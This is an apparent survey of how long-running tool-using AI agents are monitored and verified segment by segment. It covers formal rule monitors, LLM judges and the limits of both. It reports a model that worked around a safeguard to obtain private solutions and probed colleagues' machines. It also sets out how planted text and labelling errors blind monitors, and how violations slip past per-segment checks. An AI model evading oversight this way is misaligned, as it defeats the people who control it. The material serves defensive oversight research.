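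The two studies' results probably differ because of what their rules require. Agent-C enforces a policy that leaves many ways to do the task, while AgentLTL's rules prescribe one procedure, so a model that would have found the answer another way has to switch methods. AgentLTL's accuracy score also counts every correct answer, even from runs that broke the rules. I expect blocking to be safest when the rules forbid certain actions but leave the method open.

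Another option is to train the agent to follow the rules. Elkoussy and Perez used the compliance score as half of the reward when they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short examples. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its average number of tool calls per run fell from 50.5 to 9.1. They trained only this model, so it's unclear whether larger models would benefit as much.

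### What a piecewise check of these rules would need

None of the three studies split its trajectories into segments, but the rules determine what a piecewise check would need, as earlier sections explained. The table sorts the 14 rules that the replay study lists in full and seven types of rule from AgentLTL (the six derived from reference runs and the one about answers). The sorting and counts are our own.

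| What the check needs | Replay study | AgentLTL | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, combined with "and" or "or" | 0 | 3 | The agent made a call with the arguments given in the prompt |
| A window | 5 | 0 | An export requires consent from the last 24 hours |
| A carried state of fixed size | 7 | 3 | A deletion requires an earlier approval; calls come in the prescribed order |
| A record that can grow with the whole history | 2 | 1 | A payee must have appeared in earlier account data |

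Of these 21 rules and types of rule, 18 can be checked using only single steps, a window of steps, or a carried state of fixed size. For "a deletion requires an earlier approval", the carried state is one bit. For the prescribed order of calls, it is how many calls in the sequence the agent has already made.

The other three need lists of everything that might matter later, such as every payee seen so far. More of the rules would need such lists if they were stricter. For example, the replay study recommends that an approval apply to one exact payee and amount, and a checker would then have to remember each approval separately.

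The windows are measured in hours, so overlapping segments would have to share a period of time rather than a number of steps. The logs for testing these rules were written for the study, because none of the three attack collections contains timestamps. MonPoly gave the expected verdicts on these logs, but the logs don't show how often real agents break such rules.

Agent-C's policies fit the same categories. The rule "Refunds go to the original payment method or a gift card" can be checked from a single step, because Agent-C can look up how the customer paid in the shop's database. Without that lookup, the checker would need to find the purchase in the log, which might not include it. Checking "The agent must open a file before reading it" requires a list of the files opened so far. Agent-C's language has no "next" operator, so it can't express rules about adjacent steps.

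These proportions may be too favourable to piecewise checking, since researchers who build monitors naturally pick rules that monitors can check. A company's own rules for its agents would probably deal more with the content of messages and the quality of the work.

### From tool calls to propositions

The weakest step in these systems is translating a log's tool names, arguments and results into the propositions that a formula contains, such as "approval" or "moves money". A program or model has to do this before the monitor can apply its rule, and the monitor will apply the rule even if the translation is wrong.

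*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* assigns categories to tools by looking for keywords in their names. To test this, researchers labelled 54 tools by hand, and the keywords gave the right main category for 47 of them (87%). When tools could belong to several categories, 90% of the categories assigned were correct, and the keywords found 84% of the correct categories. Because labels are assigned per tool, a wrong label recurs every time the agent uses that tool.

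The keywords for approvals originally included "ack", as in "acknowledge", which also occurs in the name of the messaging service Slack. 595 calls that added people to a Slack workspace or removed them were therefore wrongly counted as approvals, and each one turned off all the rules for the rest of its run. Correcting this raised detection in that part of the benchmark from 40.3% to 63.9%.

A wrong label affects the verdict on only one step when a rule applies to single steps, but it can affect later verdicts when the rule carries state forward. For example, if an earlier reviewer reported an approval that never happened, the reviewer of a later segment could label every step correctly and still pass a violation.

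Better labels don't necessarily make a rule more precise. Replacing the keyword labels with hand-made ones for those 54 tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised false alarms from 29.3% to 43.9%. Both rose because the keywords had missed risky actions in harmless runs as well as in attacks.

An attacker can also interfere with the translation. The rule about payees originally treated a payee as known if the name appeared in the right format in earlier text, and an attacker may be able to write some of that text. In a test, one planted line hid 94% of the suspicious transfers that the rule had flagged, and a similar line hid 99% of the suspicious emails. The researchers then accepted only names returned by a lookup that the agent itself had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. This fix needs a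 log that keeps every result with its call, which is another reason not to split a trajectory between a call and its result. The fix wouldn't help against an attacker who controls the lookup tool.

Agent-C reads exact tool names and arguments and queries the database instead of relying on keywords. Approvals remain a problem. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the user's confirmation, and the rules check whether the agent has called it. An agent that calls the tool without asking the user would pass. It would be safer for the user interface to record the confirmation.

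In AgentLTL, most propositions are tool names and arguments, so there is little to translate. The rule about answers is an exception, because a program has to pick out the names of files and functions from free text. Elkoussy and Perez compared the program's verdicts with those of a language model that read the whole trajectory. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but mainly because both rejected most answers (the program accepted 20.9% and the model 6.4%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. Without human labels for these runs, we can't tell which was more accurate.

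SENTINEL (October 2025) also applies formal safety checks, but to embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated world. The translation is even harder for these agents because a log of the commands sent to the robot may not show whether a proposition such as "the stove is off" is true.

### How long the tested runs were

The tested trajectories were short. AgentLTL's tasks required between 2 and 50 tool calls. STAC's 483 attacks produced 357 events relevant to the rules, an average of less than one per attack. Agent-C's ordinary tasks took eight minutes on average with Qwen3-32B. An agent that makes one call every ten seconds makes 8,640 calls in a day, over 170 times as many as AgentLTL's longest task required.

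A conventional monitor would be fast enough. Even in its slowest test, MonPoly processed about 52,000 events per second, so it could check that day's log in less than a second, using very little memory. It is harder to predict how long Agent-C would take on such a run, because each new call adds to the formula the solver must handle. The experiments gave the solver up to two minutes per check. Under Agent-C's algorithm, a call goes ahead only if the solver finds a way to comply, so a check that ran out of time would block the call even if the call broke no rule.

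False alarms are a bigger concern. The general rules in the replay study fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, each a single office task. If a long run were like ten such tasks in a row, with independent alarms, about 97% of harmless long runs would trigger at least one. A reviewer would then learn almost nothing from knowing that a run had triggered an alarm, and would have to check each alarm separately.

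Wrong labels can also do more damage in long runs. A false approval at the start of a five-call run can hide at most four later violations, but in a day-long run it can disable a rule for thousands of steps. Approvals that expire or apply to only one action would limit the damage, but they need timestamps and identifiers that current benchmarks mostly leave out.

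## How well do language models judge a trajectory segment by segment?

A formal monitor can check that an approval came before a refund, but a person or a language model has to judge whether reading a fourth manual brought the agent closer to helping the customer.

Such questions are hard even when the trajectory isn't split into segments. In *OSWorld-Pro*, people and models labelled every step of the same computer tasks, and each model read the whole run in one request. The table shows how well each model's labels agreed with the human labels, on a scale where 100 is perfect and rare answers count as much as common ones.

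| Question about a step | People | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Did it make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Was the subgoal feasible at that point? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The model was almost as good as people at recognising what a step was for, but much worse at telling whether it helped. Ambiguous cases, such as an edit that adds both a feature and a bug, explain only part of this gap, because two people working independently usually agreed about progress.

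### Summarise, outline, decide

Systems that judge a long run in segments typically use a model call to summarise each segment, another to arrange the summaries into an outline, and a final call to judge the run. STITCH, from *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, is a variant of this design. A summary can omit a fact that the final judge needs, so a more careful design uses the summaries as an index and gives the judge the original text of the steps they point to.

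Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, built a system of this kind to find the step where a failed run went wrong. They call it RCTA, for Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution, and it works like this:

1. Fixed rules cut the log into segments of at most 80 steps and, where possible, at most 32,000 characters. They prefer to cut where one agent finishes or hands work to another. Each segment after the first also includes up to five steps from the one before.
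2. A language model reads each segment, describes its purpose and lists the steps that may have something to do with the failure.
3. A second prompt groups the summaries into phases of the run.
4. A program fetches the original text of up to 80 of the listed steps, and adds earlier messages in which one agent gave another its instructions.
5. A final prompt compares the steps with the instructions, then names the step and the role responsible.

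A run with *m* segments takes *m* + 2 calls, not counting retries. The *m* summaries don't depend on each other, so they could run in parallel, unlike STITCH's batches.

### What counts as the root cause

LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from five benchmarks in areas such as software repair, travel planning and web browsing. A run's root cause is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was still unrepaired when the run ended. A later step that only carries the error forward doesn't count. If one agent gives a faulty instruction and another follows it, the instruction is the root cause.

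In one run, a user asked for a three-day trip costing at most $1,200. At step 73, an agent began recording nightly room prices as prices for two nights. The room the agents chose cost $317 a night, so two nights ($634) and flights ($596) actually came to $1,230 before food. One agent later approved the budget. Another corrected an arithmetic mistake in the food allowance but not the room price. A reviewer who saw only the segment with the budget check would have found figures that added up.

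Twenty-two master's and doctoral students labelled the runs, typically taking 30 to 40 minutes for each. In the main round, more than one student labelled 294 of the runs. On those runs, two students named the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team discarded 60 of 1,200 runs.

A method's answer may therefore be defensible even if it names a different step from the reference. Zhang and colleagues also scored RCTA on those 294 runs against one student's label, picked at random for each run. It matched 23.5% of the time, a little more than half as often as another student did.

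### Whole log or segments?

Zhang and colleagues ran six methods with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how often five of them named exactly the right step.

| Method | All runs | 10–63 steps | 221–728 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | 7.6% | 21.4% | 1.9% |
| Log read step by step | 5.3% | 13.4% | 0.5% |
| Binary search, halving the log each time | 3.4% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
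| ECHO (layered context, several analysts vote) | 13.2% | 27.9% | 6.1% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 34.8% | 23.6% |

RCTA was 1.6 times as accurate as the single prompt on the shortest runs and 12 times as accurate on the longest. In the groups of longer runs, RCTA's accuracy stayed between about 18% and 24%, while the single prompt's fell sharply. The groups contain different mixes of tasks, so length may not be the only cause. The average log, at about 182,000 characters or roughly 45,000 tokens, fits in a current model's context window, so lack of space probably isn't the cause. The model usually had the faulty step in its context but picked another one.

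Dividing the log was not enough by itself, since reading step by step and binary search both did worse than the single prompt. Binary search is especially fragile because one wrong choice of half excludes the root cause from the rest of the search. A run of 128 steps takes seven halvings, so a judge that chose the correct half 80% of the time would find the root cause only 21% of the time.

The comparison doesn't show how much of RCTA's lead comes from its segments. RCTA also fetches original text, adds instructions and checks its output, and the methods didn't have equal budgets. Zhang and colleagues tested RCTA with some parts removed, but they kept the segments the same. The lead also depends on the model. On a smaller set of 200 runs, switching from the single prompt to RCTA raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 7.5% to 27.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0% to 30.0%. By contrast, in the test of the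 AgentPProf profiler described earlier, the judge ranked faults slightly better with the full runs than with a profile and selected groups.

None of the studies here makes a clean comparison, which would give the same model the same log and question and change only whether the model reads the log whole or in segments.

### Where the evidence gets lost

The tests on 200 runs also show where RCTA fails. The steps listed from the summaries included the true root cause in 51.0% of runs, and adding the earlier instructions raised this to 63.0%. The final answer was right in 28.0% of runs. In the 37.0% of runs where the root cause was not included, the last judge never received the original text of that step. In more than half of the other runs, it received the text but still chose the wrong step.

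In 41 of the 200 runs, the root cause was an instruction that one agent had given another. RCTA found 51.2% of these root causes, but only 24.4% when Zhang and colleagues withheld the added instructions. In 39 comparable runs where the root cause lay elsewhere, withholding them made no difference. The groups are small and the analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, because a judge that sees an agent doing what it was told has no reason to flag that step.

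A judge that reads a segment of only 30 steps can attend to each one, and its answer narrows the fault's location to that segment. But it has less context for deciding whether a step was a mistake, so someone has to choose which earlier facts to include. RCTA includes instructions because its designers expected faults to spread through them. This would not help much with a fault that spread through a file on disk.

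All the runs in LongRCA Bench failed, and RCTA's task is to find the cause, so its results don't measure how often it would find fault with a successful run.

### Small questions about a huge record

Splitting a trajectory between steps can leave pieces that are still too long for many models to read. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 runs of a research agent that averaged 33 steps and 8.2 million tokens, or about 246,000 tokens per step.

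The DeepVerifier system breaks verification into smaller questions. A model first lists the sources the agent visited at each step and what it found there. It compares this list with a catalogue of common failures, such as relying on the wrong source or drawing a conclusion too early. It then writes at most three follow-up questions, such as whether a certain report contains a certain figure. Another agent looks up the answers on the web, and a judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4.

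Wan and colleagues tested this on web research tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Their percentages correspond to 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones:

| Verifier | Wrong answers rejected, of 42 | Right answers rejected, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that can't look anything up | 6 | 0 |
| Agent that can look things up, without small questions | 20 | 3 |
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 |

Asking small questions caught ten more wrong answers and rejected seven more right ones. Wan and colleagues consider this an improvement because their combined measure rises from 61.5 to 73.2, but someone who has to investigate every rejection might not. Wan and colleagues attribute the extra detections to the fact that an agent without small questions tends to solve the whole task again, and so repeats the original agent's mistakes.

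The false rejections are harmful when the agent uses the verdicts to revise its work. On the full set of tasks, accuracy rose from about 52% to 60% after four rounds of feedback, then fell slightly as the verifier kept rejecting some correct answers.

DeepVerifier takes its questions from the list of sources and findings, so if the list omits something, no question about it will follow.

### Splitting the criteria instead of the run

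*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the judging standard into three criteria and applies each to the whole run. The judge model reads two attempts at the same task and scores both on one criterion at a time: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, or whether the logs are free of errors. Accuracy is how often a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one. On terminal tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and averaging the three scores gave 78.3%.

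The gain is small, but this method loses no context. A checker could combine it with segments, which would require three judgements per segment instead of one.

Kwok and colleagues also found that judges can identify a difference between two attempts without reflecting it in their scores. In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. In one attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the other, it built a new database and never checked the results on the real one. The judge's output mentioned the missing check as a minor point, and on a scale from 1 to 5 both attempts got the same score in 88 of 100 readings. Kwok and colleagues then used a 20-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. With this method, the better attempt scored higher in 77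 readings and lower in 23.

They also scored the beginnings of runs to see whether the score tracks progress. The rank correlation between the step number and the score was 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones (1 would mean that the score rises at every step). A supervisor can therefore learn little from a rising score alone about whether a run will succeed. Rank correlation ignores how far the score rises, so the score's level may still be informative.

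### What "verified" means

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that divides a request into up to six subtasks and carries them out one after another. Its verifier checks the final product rather than each subtask, comparing that product with the request and with the answers and files from the subtasks. In one run, a subtask to edit a slide deck failed with a file error. The verifier detected at the end that the deck was missing, and the agent then produced it.

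On a benchmark of 104 everyday tasks, 95 products passed this verifier at the first attempt. The agent tried to repair the other nine, and six of those then passed. The benchmark's own judge, also a language model, gave full marks to only 58 tasks, with an average score of 0.821 out of 1. So at least 43 of the 101 products that OneDayAgent had passed fell short of full marks. The pass rate clearly doesn't measure how good the work was, though the benchmark may well be stricter than a user would be.

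The final check was still worth having. Without subtasks or verification, the average score was 0.771. Verification alone raised it to 0.804 and added about two minutes per task. Dividing the work into subtasks gave the same gain but added over ten minutes. With both, the score reached 0.821.

The four systems answer different questions, so their figures can't be compared:

| System | What the final judge reads | What its verdict means |
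|---|---|---|
| RCTA | Outline, summaries and the text of selected steps | This step caused the failure |
| DeepVerifier | Summary, suspected errors and answers to a few questions | The agent's final answer is mostly or entirely right |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | Two whole runs | This run is better than that one |
| OneDayAgent | The request, subtask answers and the final product | The product meets the request |

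None of these verdicts means that the agent behaved acceptably throughout. The office assistant that sent a confidential report outside could pass the checks in DeepVerifier or OneDayAgent if the work it delivered was good.

### How false alarms add up

Now suppose a judge does look for unacceptable behaviour, segment by segment, and the run fails if any segment fails. Let *p* be the chance that the judge flags a segment with nothing wrong in it. If the judge's errors are independent, a clean run of *n* segments gets through without an alarm with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

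1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. To hold the total to 5%, *p* must be 1 − 0.95<sup>1/200</sup>, or about 0.026%.

| Segments | Clean runs with an alarm, at 1% per segment | Rate per segment that holds the total to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.10% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.026% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 0.005% |

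An alarm in a run of 200 segments is weak evidence of a violation. Suppose one run in 100 contains a violation, confined to one segment, and the judge catches it 90% of the time. Then only about 1.1% of runs with an alarm contain a violation, barely more than the 1% among all runs.

Even the assumed 1% may be optimistic. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general-purpose models judged without screenshots whether 292 web-agent runs had succeeded. When they called a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. A checker who flagged every run not called successful would flag between a third and two thirds of the successful ones. Judging whether a whole run succeeded is a different task from spotting a forbidden action in five steps, so the false-alarm rate for segments could be far lower, but it would have to be measured.

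Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. The step-by-step judge that Mohammadi tested flagged none of 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to 3.6%. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.026% would require about 11,700 clean segments with no false alarms.

Longer segments give the judge fewer chances to be wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean segments, splitting a 1,000-step run into 20 segments of 50 steps instead of 200 segments of five lowers the share of clean runs with an alarm from 87% to 18%. But the judge may make more mistakes on longer segments, and a tenfold increase in the error rate per segment would cancel this improvement.

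A checker could also ignore isolated flags. If a run of 200 segments fails only when at least five are flagged, about 5% of clean runs fail. But a single leaked report usually produces a single flag, so this rule would miss most leaks. The rule suits faults that recur, such as a habit of skipping tests.

Reading flagged segments a second time is usually better. A clean run has two flagged segments on average, so this adds little work. If the second judge also has a false-alarm rate of 1% and its errors are independent of the first judge's, only 0.01% of clean segments are flagged twice, and about 2% of clean runs contain such a segment. Detection also falls, because two judges that each catch 90% of violations both catch only 81%.

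### When the errors are correlated

The second reading helps much less when the two judges make the same mistakes. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, perhaps because both mistake ordinary customer names for confidential data, 0.5% of clean segments fail both readings. About 63% of clean runs then raise an alarm, compared with 2% if the judges' errors were independent.

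Judges seem to share errors of this kind. Kwok and colleagues averaged 16 readings by the same model, and accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 77.5%. If the errors were independent, a majority of 15 such readings would be right about 98% of the time. Kwok and colleagues attribute the small gain to biases the readings share on hard examples. *OSWorld-Pro* found one such bias in GPT-5.6 Sol. At its highest reasoning setting, the model called a subgoal infeasible in 5.1% of cases, while people did so in 15.3%, so another reading by the same model would probably be too optimistic as well.

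Some errors vary between repeated attempts. When Zhang and colleagues applied RCTA three times to each of 30 runs, any two attempts named the same step in only 50% to 57% of the runs. Repetition can average out some of that variation, but a different model, or a different question such as DeepVerifier's, has a better chance of exposing a shared bias.

When a judge's errors are correlated within a run, fewer clean runs can raise false alarms. Suppose one clean run in ten contains the customer names that trigger these errors, and the judge flags 10% of the segments in those runs and none in the others. The average rate is still 1% per segment, but only about 10% of clean runs raise an alarm, compared with 87% if the errors were independent. Each of those runs has about 20 flags, which a reviewer might recognise as the same mistake repeated.

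If you don't know how the errors are related, you can divide the acceptable chance of at least one error by the number of segments to get a limit for each segment. This works because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the segments' error rates, however the errors are related. For example, an error rate of 0.025% on each of 200 segments keeps the overall chance at 5% or below.

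Correlated errors also make recurring violations easier to miss. If an agent breaks a rule in five segments and the judge has an independent 50% chance of catching each violation, the judge catches at least one 97% of the time. If the judge instead applies the rule correctly throughout half of all runs and misapplies it throughout the rest, that rate falls to 50%, the same as for a single violation.

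All these calculations assume that a violation lies within a single segment, where a good enough judge could recognise it. They don't cover a violation spread over several segments, like the office assistant's leak. Lowering the error rate or adding more readings of the same segments can't reveal that kind of violation.

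## Which violations can every segment-level check miss?

Reviewers who never make a mistake can still pass every segment of an unacceptable run. Carrying one fact from segment to segment caught the office assistant's leak, but only because someone had already written the rule about confidential files and so knew which fact to carry. Carrying facts forward doesn't work when nobody has written a rule for an effect that builds up, when the steps are harmful only because of what they lead to, when the requirement compares one run with another, or when no checker has the whole record.

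### Effects that nobody is counting

A mobile operator can divide its network into several virtual networks and reserve one for emergency services. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that divides capacity among these networks and, with no attacker involved, gradually lowers the emergency network's priority. Each change passes its own check, but the emergency network eventually misses the recovery time that the rules require.

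For example, suppose the check allows any transfer of up to 2% of total capacity, and the emergency network starts with 30% and needs 15% to recover in time. Eight transfers of 2% leave it with 14%, too little to recover in time. If no segment contains more than three of these transfers, every reviewer finds only permitted transfers.

The total would be as easy to carry as the earlier refund total. The difficulty is that the requirement concerns how quickly the network recovers, while the agent's checks concern single transfers, so someone has to work out which transfers threaten recovery and write a rule that adds them up. Lotfi and colleagues point out that tools for deriving formal rules from written standards can't guarantee that the rules are complete. In their similar hospital example, an agent brings forward several discharges, each for a good reason, but together they break a requirement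 on total observation time. Both examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often such violations happen.

### Acceptable steps toward an unacceptable outcome

Other violations involve no quantity that a checker could add up across segments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staff trial of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, while trying to solve a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to obtain them. When a safeguard blocked its first attempt, the model worked around it through steps that could each look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome.

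OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

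This is weak evidence about how well the monitor works. OpenAI doesn't give a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of runs. It also notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. The situations came from known incidents, so they don't show how the monitor would handle new kinds of incident. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it had also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, which may account for some of the improvement.

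The model had written, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the safeguard. A reviewer who saw only one segment might have caught this if the segment included one of those statements. Many formal monitors check only tool calls and results, so they would not detect such statements. An agent that doesn't state its intentions would be harder to catch by any method.

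### Requirements that compare runs

A property is a set of trajectories, so a single trajectory either belongs to it or doesn't. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced hyperproperties, which are sets of sets of trajectories. An agent satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all trajectories it can produce is one of those sets.

The classic example is noninterference, which means that secret information has no effect on what outsiders can see. As *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) puts it, any two trajectories with the same "low" (public) inputs must have the same low outputs. LTL can't express this because its formulas refer to one path at a time. HyperLTL, a logic that Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, can refer to several:

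for all paths π and π′: G(π and π′ have the same public inputs) → G(π and π′ have the same public outputs).

*PACE* (2026) adapts the idea to tool-using agents, whose behaviour is partly random. If two situations differ only in a secret, an observer should be almost unable to tell the agent's outgoing messages apart.

Useful agents need a weaker version, since an assistant that arranges meetings has to reveal something about its user's calendar. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why they are busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so either offer is fine by itself. Together, the offers violate the requirement that two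 runs with the same task and the same free slots lead to the same offer.

Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor of single runs can catch such violations without false alarms:

1. Any trajectory agrees with itself, so a set that contains only one trajectory always meets the requirement.
2. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any single trajectory.
3. Such a monitor detects no violations at all.

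Cutting the log into segments changes nothing, because the combined verdict still depends on one run. A log also can't prove that the agent complied, because an assistant that ignores the reasons for busy slots and one that uses them can both produce the log that ends with slot 10.

Tests of nine language models matched the proof's prediction. When the models checked each step separately, eight of them blocked nothing in 30 trials with such pairs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, but also in one of 30 harmless trials. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time. When given both runs together, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

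If false alarms are acceptable, a monitor can also block every message after the assistant has read the reasons. Showing the part of the system that writes the offer only which slots are free prevents the violation, because the reasons then can't influence the offer.

### What a second run adds

The proof allows no false alarms, but a monitor that makes some errors may still be useful. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how useful it can be. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of leaking runs that a monitor blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves. For any monitor that reads one run,

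balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the logs of leaking runs differ from those of clean runs. It is 0 if every log is equally likely in both groups and 1 if no log can occur in both. The bound follows from the definitions. A monitor approves some set of logs, its balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between the two groups' probabilities of falling in that set, and TV is the largest difference any set can have.

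Xu tested this on a system that stores personal data for several customers. When a customer asks for an item of their own data, the system may give another customer's instead. If the two values look equally plausible, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat chance. Language models used as monitors scored about 50%, whether the transcript had 2 turns or 64. If the wrong value is obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scores 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%. None of them was newer than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may well do better.

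For values that look equally plausible, the models needed a second run with different data for the other customer:

| What the models had | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, with instructions to imagine a second and compare | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% |
| Two actual runs and a rule for comparing them | 90.0% |

As with the branching-time claims discussed earlier, someone has to run the agent again under controlled conditions.

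Randomness makes the comparison harder, because an agent that leaks nothing may still word its answer differently the second time. Comparing only the requested item detected 99.7% of leaks in that item but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing everything detected 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean pairs. If a secret changes the probability of some answer by ε, the number of runs needed to detect the change grows in proportion to 1/ε², so an effect half as large takes four times as many runs.

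Pandey and colleagues ran such an audit on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leaks of this kind in 80 scheduling episodes, which puts the rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis reported a leak, but the program had counted a word that happened to vary between conditions, and the agent had offered the same slots in both.

### Records that no checker holds together

A violation can also be spread over several sessions or agents. Suppose one agent reads a confidential file and passes some figures from it to an agent at another company, and the second agent emails them to a customer. Neither agent's log contains both the file and the email, so each company could carry perfect summaries between the segments of its own log and still miss the leak.

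Joining such logs is difficult, as Lotfi and colleagues explain. Under Agent2Agent, a widely used protocol for passing tasks between agents, an agent can identify its caller but not who made the original request or which agents handled the task in between. It also can't inspect another agent's memory or tools. Standards for signed records of delegation exist, but agent protocols treat them as optional.

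Once a checker has all the logs, with consistent times and identifiers, checking the figures in the email is an ordinary information-flow problem. Complete logs may not be enough to check a requirement that compares runs, because the comparison may need a run that never took place. Logs from many runs can still reveal patterns. Xu describes work by Stein and colleagues (2026) that pools evidence from 10 to 600 trajectories to find abuse that no single trajectory reveals.

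### How far the replies reach

The table lists proposed methods for catching violations that segment-level checks miss in three of the four cases. None of these methods can check a requirement that compares runs, because each examines only one run.

| Reply | Effects nobody counts | Acceptable steps, unacceptable outcome | Split records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry more state | Yes, once someone writes the rule | Only if a rule can describe the outcome | Only if the state passes between sessions and agents |
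| Authorise each subgoal | Only if the approved task sets a limit | Yes, if the task's limits can be written formally | Only for work under one approved task |
| Predict drift | Only effects that the risk levels track | Only outcomes already defined as violations | No |
| Check the whole outline | Only if the outline keeps the amounts | Yes, but with no guarantee | Only if someone brings the outlines together |

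### Carrying more state

Pandey and colleagues also tested a violation that builds up within one run. The user had consented to the agent, Qwen3-30B, sharing only a limited total amount of calendar information. Without a guard, the agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 violations in 60 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. A guard that tracked everything shared so far left none, and it blocked nothing in 120 control runs.

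The last guard worked because someone had set a limit to enforce. The same method would work for the emergency network only after someone identified the quantity to track.

### Authorising the agent's own subgoals

A long-running agent keeps setting itself new subgoals and can lose track of the original task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat each new subgoal as a request for permission. A person first approves a formal contract that lists the whole task's permitted action sequences, forbidden states, resources and obligations. Before a subgoal becomes active, a program checks that the subgoal allows only what both its parent goal and the contract allow. A second check runs just before each action takes effect. Neither check takes the agent's written explanations into account.

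In one example, an agent has to find out why a software release failed. It is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the software and to direct live traffic, but not to send live traffic to an unreviewed version. The agent then changes its goal to getting the live system to respond and drops the review. The checking program rejects the new goal before any traffic moves, even though each planned action is individually permitted.

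Zhu and Wang built 48 cases in which the plan drifts outside the task and 48 matching cases in which it doesn't. The table gives results for the drifted cases:

| Control | Reached a forbidden state | Finished despite the drift |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 33 | 44 |
| Comparison of each step with the declared purpose | 33 | 39 |
| Check of the full history and planned actions | 0 | 11 |
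| Full subgoal authorisation | 0 | 0 |

All 48 harmless cases finished under full authorisation. Most of the 11 drifted cases that passed the history check involved access to extra resources or an outdated approval. Authorising a subgoal took a median of 84 microseconds.

Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and no language model chose the actions, so the results show that the program enforces its contracts, not how often real agents would drift. Their implementation handles at most 64 goals and 64 actions in a planned sequence, limits that a long run could exceed. The method also depends on how precise the contract is. A contract that gave access only to the files for the current problem would rule out a subgoal of obtaining other systems' solutions, whatever steps the agent planned, but a vague one might not.

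Several agents can work under the same contract, which covers some split records. The program refuses to combine work from separately approved tasks.

### Predicting drift toward a violation

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to warn of violations before they happen. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to estimate a table **P** of the probabilities of moving from one level to another in one step. The chance of reaching "violated" within *h* steps is an entry of **P**<sup>*h*</sup>. The monitor intervenes when this chance exceeds a threshold.

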